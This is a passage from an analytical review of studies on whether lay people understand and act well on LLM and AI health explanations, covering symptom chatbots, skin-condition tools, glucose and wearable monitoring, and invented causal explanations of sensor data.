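The models also made mistakes. Two focused on a single term that was not central to the scenario, such as "Saudi Arabia". Another recommended calling an incomplete American phone number and, in the same conversation, the Australian emergency number.

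Even more was lost after the model answered. Each model mentioned a relevant condition in at least 65.7% of its conversations, but participants named one in fewer than 34.5%. So in at least 31% of conversations, the model mentioned a relevant condition and the participant left it out. The chatbots suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and 34.0% of these were right. Participants listed 1.33 conditions on average, of which 38.7% were right, so they chose hardly better than if they had picked from the chatbot's suggestions at random.

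Good medical content probably failed to help mainly because participants lacked the knowledge needed to use it. They had to know that a sudden onset matters before they would think to type it, and they had to judge which of two suggested conditions fitted better. Some used other cues, and one participant explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

Participants also had to decide how urgently to act, so naming the condition would not have been enough. The models' own advice on urgency was mediocre, and they chose the best response in 56.3% of cases on average.

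The scoring may somewhat exaggerate the gap between 95% and 34.5%. It did not penalize wrong conditions, so a model that listed five possibilities had more chances of a match than a person who listed one. This does not affect the finding that participants made poor use of what the chatbots told them.

### When the AI is always right

A Google experiment distinguishes the quality of the AI's output from how people interpret it. *JAMA Dermatology* published the experiment, and Sayres and Liu (2026) summarised it in *Research into how AI can help users understand skin conditions*. The researchers showed 2,345 lay people photographs and medical histories from real skin cases and asked them to imagine the cases were their own.

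One group searched with the tools they normally used. A second group used an AI tool that showed three to seven possible conditions as cards, with textbook pictures and details of symptoms and treatments. A third group used the same tool with dermatologists' diagnoses in place of the AI's, which shows what people would do with an AI that always agreed with dermatologists.

| | Own search tools | AI predictions | Dermatologists' diagnoses |
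|---|---|---|---|
| Named the condition correctly | 8% | 23% | 36% |
| Chose the right next step | 60% | No reliable change | 63.5% |

The tool clearly helped people name conditions. But even when shown the dermatologists' diagnoses, almost two thirds of people did not name the condition correctly, partly because some did not try. Their choice of next step improved by only 3.5 points. People who saw the AI's predictions were also slightly more likely than the control group to choose a less urgent step than a dermatologist would (30% versus 27%).

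Sayres and Liu suggest that the information was too general. Dermatologists had written the text on each card about a condition in general, so a reader could learn that a rash was eczema without learning whether it needed a doctor this week. The lay people who read explanations about moles benefited more from an AI, perhaps because its prediction directly answered their question. Mrs K.'s message similarly tells her to call the nurse today, whereas a list of conditions that cause weight gain would leave her to decide whether to call.

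This tool was a set of clickable cards rather than a chatbot, so the result suggests that the difficulty of acting on medical information is not specific to conversation.

### Exam questions and simulated patients

Developers usually test a medical chatbot before release by giving it exam questions or having it talk to another LLM that plays a patient. Bean and colleagues checked whether either method would have predicted the results of their experiment with people.

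The researchers selected 236 questions that mentioned conditions relevant to their scenarios from MedQA, a collection of medical licensing exam questions. They then compared each model's exam score on a scenario's topic with the results of the people who had used that model for that scenario. In all 30 comparisons, the exam score was higher than participants' accuracy in naming conditions, and in 26 it was higher than their accuracy in choosing a response. In several cases a model scored above 80% while its users scored below 20%.

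Bean and colleagues describe the exam scores as largely uncorrelated with the results from people, but report no coefficient. Some of the mismatch may be noise. For example, only six questions concerned tinnitus, so a single answer could move that score by 17 percentage points. The evidence that exam scores overstate how well people will do is much stronger than the evidence that the two are unrelated.

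GPT-4o played the simulated patients. Given a scenario and instructions to act as a patient without medical knowledge, it consulted one of the three models and then answered the same two questions as the human participants. Across 300 conversations, simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the best response 57.3% of the time, doing better than real people on both.

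The simulated patients also varied much less than real people, who disagreed with one another when given the same scenario. Each model went through each scenario ten times, and in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, the simulated patients chose the best response either every time or never. An LLM playing a patient has the whole scenario in its instructions, and telling it to have no medical knowledge probably doesn't stop it from mentioning the symptoms that matter.

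The researchers then tested whether scenarios that were easy for simulated patients were also easy for people. They report regression slopes, not correlations. A slope of 1 would mean people scored ten points higher in scenarios where simulated patients scored ten points higher, and a slope of 0 would mean no relation.

| Model consulted | Choosing the best response | Naming a relevant condition |
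|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.33 ± 0.25 | −0.01 ± 0.34 |
| Llama 3 | 0.31 ± 0.31 | −0.17 ± 0.29 |
| Command R+ | 0.20 ± 0.38 | −0.01 ± 0.51 |

The simulated patients nearly always scored 0% or 100% on the choice of response, so a slope of 0.33 means roughly that people did 33 points better on scenarios the simulated patients always got right than on scenarios the simulated patients always got wrong. The simulated scores therefore tell us only a little about how people will do. There was no sign of a relation between simulated and human scores for naming conditions. Each slope is estimated from only ten scenarios, so the margins of error are wide and a moderate relation remains possible in some cases.

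A developer who ran only these tests would have concluded that all three models were ready to advise the public. Like content scores, exam questions can show that a model lacks medical knowledge, but a good score does not show that a worried person will get that knowledge from the model.

### Healthy participants and older models

The participants were not ill and received £2.25 each. Someone with a real headache can answer a question about the pain by paying attention to it, but has to notice the symptoms without a written list. Bean and colleagues also chose common conditions, and note that results might differ for rare ones.

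The experiment ran between August and October 2024, and much stronger models have since replaced all three that it tested. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but say it is unclear whether their users would benefit. More medical knowledge could hardly help users name conditions, because the old models already named them about 95% of the time when given the full scenario. To help with this, a newer model would have to ask better questions or give clearer answers. There is more room to improve the models' advice on how urgently to act.

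Tests of newer systems on that kind of advice have given mixed results, and many involve no human users. *CARE-Bench* cites a 2026 study in which ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health tool, underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of clear emergencies and overestimated it in 64.8% of cases that people could have handled at home. According to Pulse, it told patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication, to see someone within 24 to 48 hours. OpenAI objected that the study did not reflect how people typically use the product.

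*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) gives that objection some support. Six frontier models gave an acceptable answer 81.8% of the time on the original study's prompts, but their errors changed with how the researchers presented the cases. With natural wording, the models tended to underestimate urgency when the description was sparse and to overestimate it when the case included objective measurements. This does not make the tools safe, because many of Bean and colleagues' participants typed sparse descriptions.

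### Chatbots that ask the questions

If people leave out important symptoms, a chatbot could interview them. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) tested this by randomly assigning 13,917 Fitbit app users with real symptoms to one of five versions of a chatbot built on Gemini 2.0 Flash. The basic version let the user lead, which Breda and colleagues say is how all the major consumer chatbots work. Two versions asked the standard questions medical students learn, such as when the symptom started and what makes it worse. The other two chose their own questions.

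All four interviewing versions were more accurate than the basic one, by about 28% on average. An answer counted as accurate if the chatbot's list of five possible diagnoses included the one the user later reported receiving from a clinician. The versions that asked standard questions reached 77.5% and those that chose their own questions reached 72.1%. This difference could be due to chance, so whether the chatbot asks questions seems to matter much more than which ones it asks.

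These accuracy figures come from a small part of the sample. Only 1,228 people reported a clinician's diagnosis, and clinicians reviewed the conversations of 517 of them. More importantly, Breda and colleagues measured the accuracy of the list, not what people decided after reading it. An interview addresses the problem of people leaving out symptoms, but users still have to choose among five possible diagnoses, and participants in the British experiment struggled to choose among about two.

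A chatbot that interviewed Mrs K. could ask whether she was breathless lying down, whether her ankles had swollen and whether she had changed her scale. She might never mention the scale unprompted. Interactive explanations may be more useful to patients if the system asks some of the questions, though supporters of these explanations usually picture the reader asking them.

People also have to notice a chatbot's questions. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) describes a chatbot that asks for missing details, which people used for their own health concerns. Only one of ten participants answered an early version's questions directly, because its long replies made them easy to miss. One participant took them for "rhetorical questions". The team later put the answer and the questions in separate columns and compared this version with an ordinary chatbot.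 The 130 participants found the questioning chatbot more helpful and better tailored to them, but showed no clear preference for using it in future. The study did not measure whether they made better decisions.

The most realistic test took place in a Boston clinic. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), an LLM system called AMIE interviewed 100 patients up to five days before an urgent care appointment. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases, and the supervising doctors never had to stop a conversation. Patients' attitudes to AI improved.

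These results provide little evidence about patients who use a chatbot unsupervised. A doctor watched every conversation live and corrected any errors with the patient straight afterwards. Clinic staff had ruled out emergencies beforehand, and all the patients had an appointment, so they had already decided to seek care. There was also no comparison group.

### Conversation against a fixed text

In the British experiment, the control group, which used ordinary web pages, did better at naming conditions than the group that talked to a chatbot. The comparison is rough because the two groups did not read the same information, and the difference may have nothing to do with the format.

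*Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination* (Sehgal, Rai and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 1,297 parents whose children had not been vaccinated against human papillomavirus, which can cause cervical cancer, or who were unsure whether their children had been. For at least three minutes, some parents read government material and others talked to GPT-4o, which was instructed to encourage vaccination and given each parent's main reason for not vaccinating. A control group did neither.

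Parents then rated how likely they were to vaccinate their child within a year. Compared with the control group, the government text raised these ratings by 0.53 standard deviations, the chatbot in its usual style by 0.48, and a version of the chatbot limited to short, conversational replies by 0.33. After 45 days, the text still had a modest effect, but neither chatbot had any. None of the three increased the number of parents who reported that their child had been vaccinated.

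The chatbots may have done slightly worse than these figures suggest. Of the parents who started the session, 39 and 33 in the two chatbot groups dropped out before giving a rating, compared with nine in the group that read the text. If the least persuadable parents were the ones who dropped out, the results would make the chatbots look better than they were. Parents typed 63 words on average, while the chatbot in its usual style wrote 821, so most of the interaction was reading. The trial measured persuasion, not understanding, but it shows that a chatbot tailored to each reader does not necessarily work better than a well-written page.

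Studies of how people read medical reports have often compared one fixed text with another. The ASCO Post describes a trial in which 200 cancer patients received either their standard CT report or a version that an LLM had simplified and a radiologist had checked. RSNA's *Using AI Could Help Patients Understand Radiology Reports* describes a study of 1,815 online volunteers in which AI summaries of radiology reports improved comprehension and reduced anxiety. The summaries also made volunteers more willing to wait for their appointment instead of calling the doctor the same day. Waiting is dangerous unless the finding is harmless, so comprehension scores need to be checked against how urgent each report's findings were.

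The researchers used volunteers so that everyone would read the same reports, whereas real patients would each have read about their own results. This is also an obstacle for a trial of chatbot conversations, because patients would ask different questions about different findings. Such a trial could still randomise patients to a fixed summary with or without a chatbot, and have clinicians judge whether each patient's next step suited their report.

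Researchers have seldom recorded such next steps. The review *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* found ten studies of symptom assessment and self-care, and these studies relied mostly on what people said about chatbots. Larger trials may change this. According to PPC Land's *one billion health questions a day what google is doing with them* (2026), Google and the healthcare company Included Health are preparing a nationwide randomised study of conversational AI in virtual care.

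## Studies of explanations for patients monitored by sensors

A monitored patient such as Mrs K. gets a message whether or not she has noticed anything, usually with no clinician nearby, whereas people who type symptoms into a chatbot already suspect that something is wrong. Researchers have mostly tested texts for monitored patients by asking specialists or another LLM to rate them. The studies with users are small, and some involved healthy volunteers.

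### Readings that never stop

A home system checks the patient every day, so rare errors add up. If it raises a false alarm on 1% of the days when a patient is well, that patient will get three or four a year on average, and has a 97% chance of at least one. After the third, Mrs K. may stop calling the nurse. False reassurance is harder to notice, because she may get no message while fluid builds up.

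Patients also compare what a device reports with what they feel. *Between algorithmic alerts and bodily sensations*, an interview study of people with coronary stents, was motivated by the concern that alerts may cause excessive worry and repeated checking when they are unclear or conflict with bodily sensations.

Patients know things that sensors cannot record. A wristband can show that Mrs K. walked half as much as usual, but not that she twisted her ankle. She reads the alert, but she may also have evidence about it, and a fixed message gives her no way to add that evidence.

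Clinicians can misjudge what patients will understand. In *The Significance of a Cerebrovascular Accident Outcome Prediction Model*, most health professionals thought that patients could understand a display about recovery from stroke if someone explained it, but several patients and family carers still struggled after a second explanation. The display did not use home sensors, but this finding is a reason for caution about the next three studies, in which no patient read the text.

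### Specialists compare answers about glucose readings

A continuous glucose monitor is a small sensor, worn on the body, that estimates blood sugar every few minutes and produces far more numbers than most people can interpret. An early test, *A case study on using a large language model*, gave GPT-4 two weeks of readings from people with type 1 diabetes. GPT-4 calculated nine of ten standard measures correctly in all ten cases, and two clinicians gave its written summaries average scores of at least 8 out of 10 for accuracy.

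*Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (Guo, Lai and colleagues, 2026) compared an LLM's answers with those of six senior diabetes specialists in the UK. The researchers built 12 cases by combining real glucose recordings with invented patients. Each case had 12 questions a patient might ask, for example about food, exercise or fear of low blood sugar. GPT-5.1 answered all 144 questions using guideline extracts, and each specialist answered 24. Three specialists rated each answer from 1 to 5 on six qualities, without being told who had written it and without rating their own.

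The LLM averaged 4.37 and the specialists 3.58. The gap was widest for empathy (1.06 points) and narrowest for following guidelines (0.50) and clinical accuracy (0.56).

The raters agreed poorly about individual answers. On a measure where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none, agreement between single ratings was 0.27 for overall quality and 0.09 for accuracy. The blinding mostly failed, because raters identified the source in 81% of their ratings. The LLM's answers averaged 211 words and the specialists' 73, although the researchers had suggested 150 to 250. Length did not explain the gap in overall scores, but raters may still have been comparing the LLM's polished style with the specialists' hurried notes.

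Raters flagged a major safety concern in 3 of 432 ratings for each source, but 20 of the 23 written comments on flagged answers were about the LLM. Most of these were about its advice on a class of diabetes drugs that the patient would not have qualified for under National Health Service weight rules. A patient probably would not notice this problem, although a specialist would.

No patient took part, and the clarity score was a specialist's guess at how easily a lay person would understand the text. The cases included details of diet, activity, treatment and the patient's own observations, which a real system would have to get from the patient. Guo and colleagues call their system a conversational agent, but each answer was a single reply, so the study provides no evidence about interactive explanations.

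### Reasons for an insulin dose

In *Interpretable Language Model for Closed-Loop Type 1 Diabetes Control*, Sarkar (2026) trained LLMs to run an insulin pump by imitating a controller that had learned dosing in simulation. The LLM uses the sensor readings to choose a dose and writes a short reason for the patient. A separate program with fixed rules then checks the dose and can reduce or block it.

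Sarkar tested the system on 20 simulated patients, and no real patients took part in the study. Human raters judged over 90% of the explanations from 100 scenarios to be consistent with the sensor data and with good diabetes teaching. Sarkar does not report how many raters there were or what scale they used.

Two praised explanations suggest that the raters were not very strict, because one of the two fits its data badly whichever way the readings are ordered. The first, which the evaluation calls "outstanding", warns of "a fast downward trend" with glucose at 165 mg/dL and earlier readings listed as 150, 130 and 200. The second describes glucose as "still rising" at 195, with earlier readings listed as 180, 165 and 150. If the newest reading is listed first, the second patient's glucose rose steadily, but the first patient's fell from 200 to 130 and then rose to 150 and 165. If the oldest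 is listed first, the first patient's glucose was falling, but the second patient's fell to 150 and then jumped to 195, which hardly fits "still rising".

This probably happened because the LLM received the word "falling" with the readings and repeated it. A rater who checked the explanation against that label would have found the two consistent.

The stated reasons may not be the real ones either. The original controller produced doses without reasons, so the LLM probably drew its reasons from general medical knowledge. If the safety program blocked a dose, the patient could read an explanation for insulin the pump never gave, unless the system also rewrote the message.

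### Neurologists review changes in daily habits

*X-BCD* (Civitarese and Bettini, 2026) used sleep monitors, smartwatches and other sensors to monitor 17 people at home for 12 to 30 months. They had mild cognitive impairment, a decline in thinking that sometimes progresses to dementia. Software looked for lasting changes in their routines, and an LLM described each change for neurologists.

The project's own neurologists reviewed a random selection of these descriptions, with the sensor data available on a dashboard. They judged whether each description was clear, useful and supported by the data, but gave no numerical scores. They found every description consistent with the data. They liked the short summary and the cautious section on possible implications, but found the account of individual habits too detailed.

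The patients supplied the data but did not review the descriptions. A description can match the dashboard and still mislead. Civitarese and Bettini acknowledge that an apparent change may come from travel, the season, a sensor fault or a watch that the patient stopped wearing. When the neurologists saw that the recorded steps had fallen, the patient might have known why.

### Causes that the sensors never recorded

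An LLM that does not know the cause of a change may give one anyway. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Stories from Sensor Traces*, measured how often this happens. They used three existing datasets on the sleep, activity and mood of American college students, and picked days on which one measure was at least one standard deviation below the student's own recent average. Three small LLMs then wrote 14,922 explanations of what had happened on those days.

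Half of the prompts only asked what might have caused the change. The others also told the LLM to stay within the data, mention what was missing and separate observations from guesses. Another LLM, Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered 16 yes-or-no questions about each explanation, such as whether it named a cause that the data did not support. The score is the share of questions answered "yes", so lower is better.

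| | StudentLife | GLOBEM | CollegeExperience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score, simple prompt | 16.8% | 13.9% | 14.2% |
| Overall score, restrictive prompt | 9.8% | 8.3% | 9.0% |
| Score on unsupported causes only, simple prompt | 39.4% | 29.5% | 32.5% |

On average, an explanation written from the simple prompt had two or three of the 16 faults. The LLMs almost never got the order of events wrong. They usually described the unusual day correctly and then attributed it to stress, fatigue or social withdrawal. Cautious wording did not solve the problem, because "may suggest stress" is still unsupported if nothing in the data points to stress.

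Giving the LLMs more data helped in two collections but not in StudentLife, which included students' own classes and deadlines. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues suggest that such details give an LLM material for a plausible story but don't show that the story is true. The restrictive prompt helped some models much more than others. On StudentLife, it cut GPT-5-nano's score from 21.4% to 8.0%, but Qwen's only from 17.0% to 14.8%.

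The way the researchers picked days may have made these errors more likely. If a measure is normally distributed, it falls at least one standard deviation below average on about 16% of days, or roughly once a week. Many of these dips probably had no particular cause, yet the researchers asked for one in the simple prompt. A home monitor that explained every dip of this size would give its user an invented reason nearly every week.

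The exact percentages are less certain than the overall pattern. As a check, two co-authors scored 100 explanations and agreed on 86% of the individual questions. They would have agreed on 79% by chance if each had answered "yes" about as often as the LLM judge did overall (12%). The researchers do not report how well the judge agreed with the co-authors. Larger LLMs might also behave differently. No student read the explanations, so the audit did not test whether people would have believed them.

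### Four days with a wristband and WhatsApp

In *LLM-Enhanced Wearables for Comprehensible Health Guidance in LMICs*, Ahsan, Irfan and colleagues (2026) built a wristband without a screen from about $13 worth of parts, for use in low- and middle-income countries. An LLM sent advice and summaries over WhatsApp and answered questions by text or voice. Twenty university students in Pakistan, aged 19 to 29, each used the system for four days.

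Only 638 of the 4,644 interactions that the system logged (14%) were messages from users. The rest were automatic messages, made up of 2,030 scheduled summaries and 1,976 recommendations, about 50 a day for each person. Students took up only 12% of the follow-up questions that the system suggested, and three turned off the summaries and asked questions when they wanted to.

Afterwards, the students rated their understanding of health data at 3.60 out of 5, up from 3.05. They felt much more aware of their heart rate (3.85, up from 2.15), but hardly any more proactive about their health (3.00, up from 2.90). Ahsan and colleagues did not test whether the students interpreted readings correctly, and they had no comparison group that went without the system or received fixed messages. Four days of paying attention to heart rate might be enough to explain the higher ratings.

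The system's accuracy makes the students' trust in it more worrying. On a standard set of recordings from 22 healthy people, the LLM's heart-rate estimates were off by 12 beats a minute on average. A conventional algorithm was off by 22 beats, but it gave no reading for 30% of the segments because the signal was too poor. The LLM gave a number for every segment, and the researchers present the resulting continuous record as an advantage separate from accuracy. But a user who sees a number cannot tell when a program that rejects poor signals would have given no reading.

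An error of 12 beats is as large as the whole rise in Mrs K.'s night-time heart rate, although averaging over a night would remove some of the error. One student concluded from the readings, "My judgment is quite wrong", and described being shocked when the sensors showed a high heart rate. The student's judgment may have been wrong, but nobody checked the readings against a medical device.

### Checking the device against the body

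In *Wearing Trust*, Meng, Liu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 31 people in China aged 61 to 76 who had used health wearables for at least four months. Many had long-term conditions such as diabetes, high blood pressure or heart disease. Participants could not see how accurate their devices were, so they relied on visible signs such as price, brand and how often the display changed. One distrusted a device that showed only a heart-rate number, and preferred one with curves they "can't really explain". If this is common, patients could trust an elaborate interactive display just because it looks complex.

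With experience, people also compared readings with how they felt. One believed a report of bad sleep only on days when they were tired. Another trusted a high heart rate after exercise, when they could feel their heart pounding, but thought similar readings at rest were exaggerated. A third had decided the device was accurate when they were running but less accurate when they were sitting.

These rules are sensible and use information the device lacks, but they have a serious weakness: a person can feel fine even when a worrying reading is correct. Meng and colleagues warn that agreement with bodily sensation can reinforce an error as easily as a correct judgement. The problem is acute in heart failure, where an early alert is meant to warn the patient before she feels breathless. If Mrs K. believes only the alerts that match her symptoms, she will ignore the most useful ones.

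The study reports how these users say they decide. It did not test the devices or observe people using them, so it does not measure how often they decide correctly.

### What patients understood, and what they did

Of these studies, the one by Reading Turchioe and colleagues is the closest to a test with Mrs K. They showed a prototype heart app to 20 people with cardiac implants and asked them questions that had right and wrong answers. Depending on the version of the screen, between 80% and 85% of participants correctly explained what the index meant, a good result given that 11 of the 20 had inadequate health literacy. Between 60% and 85% understood the threshold. One participant thought the threshold of 16 was a national average.

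When the index was well above the threshold, 70% said they would be moderately or very worried, and 80% said they would call their doctor. Participants were describing how they would react to simulated readings, during a video call with a researcher. Some authors worked for Boston Scientific, which makes the implants.

The study could not show whether people would call at the right times, because it included no false alerts. A message that frightened everyone into calling would have scored 100%. Participants could open extra screens about the sensors, but the study did not compare this with a fixed version.

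*Feasibility of a semiautomated, individualized coaching intervention for glycemic management* reports a trial in type 1 diabetes that compared 12 people who received partly automated coaching with six who received usual care. After six weeks, the median share of time that glucose stayed in the target range was 79.0% with coaching and 72.6% without, a difference that could be due to chance. The coached group had also started higher, at 81.0% against 76.2%. A larger trial with the same measurements could show whether coaching improves glucose control, but not whether patients understood the messages or simply followed them.

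*Explainable AI Using Inherently Interpretable Components for Wearable-Based Health Monitoring* (Kuschel, Vieluf and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to explain seizure detection from wearable data. The method splits each signal into components that a specialist would recognise, then removes as many as it can without changing the model's output much. The remaining components are the explanation. Like a content score, this addresses what the model used, not what a patient would make of the explanation. People often do not remember their seizures, so a patient with epilepsy may be less able than Mrs K. to confirm or correct an alert.

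### Asking the patient for the missing cause

Civitarese and Bettini print an LLM's description of a patient whose Sunday steps had fallen from about 6,700 to 4,100 and whose weekday routine had broken up. The LLM wrote that such changes might point to a reduced ability to keep up established habits. A conversation could add to this description.

If the system had first asked about Sundays, the patient might have said that they now leave the watch at home during church, so it did not record their steps then. Or the patient might really have been walking less, but for a reason unrelated to memory, such as a walking companion moving away. A fixed message could list these possibilities but could not use the patient's answer. Civitarese and Bettini plan to look for such causes in calendars, weather records and data on when people wore their devices. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues propose letting users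 correct the explanation.

The system could accept a wrong answer, because people with mild cognitive impairment may not remember what changed or may not have noticed their own decline. If a plausible reply were enough to dismiss the change, the system would miss some of the people it was built to find. An LLM could also suggest a cause itself, for example by asking whether the patient has been stressed, and then treat a polite "perhaps" as confirmation.

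A chatbot could draw the wrong conclusion from a true answer. If Mrs K. says that she has a new scale, the weight reading may be wrong. If she says that she has eaten salty soup all week, the reading is probably right, and the soup explains why fluid is building up. Either answer accounts for the weight gain, so a chatbot that treated any good explanation as reassuring could tell her not to worry in both cases. It would be safer to use her answer to choose the next check. She could weigh herself on the old scale, and the alert would stay open until she had done so or spoken to the nurse.

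A trial could test this by including both real alerts and alerts caused by faulty readings. One group of patients would get the fixed message, another a chatbot that asks questions, and a third the fixed message with one printed question, "Have you changed your scale in the past two weeks?" If the printed question led patients to catch as many faulty readings as the chatbot did, a hospital could use it instead and avoid most of the risks of a chatbot conversation.
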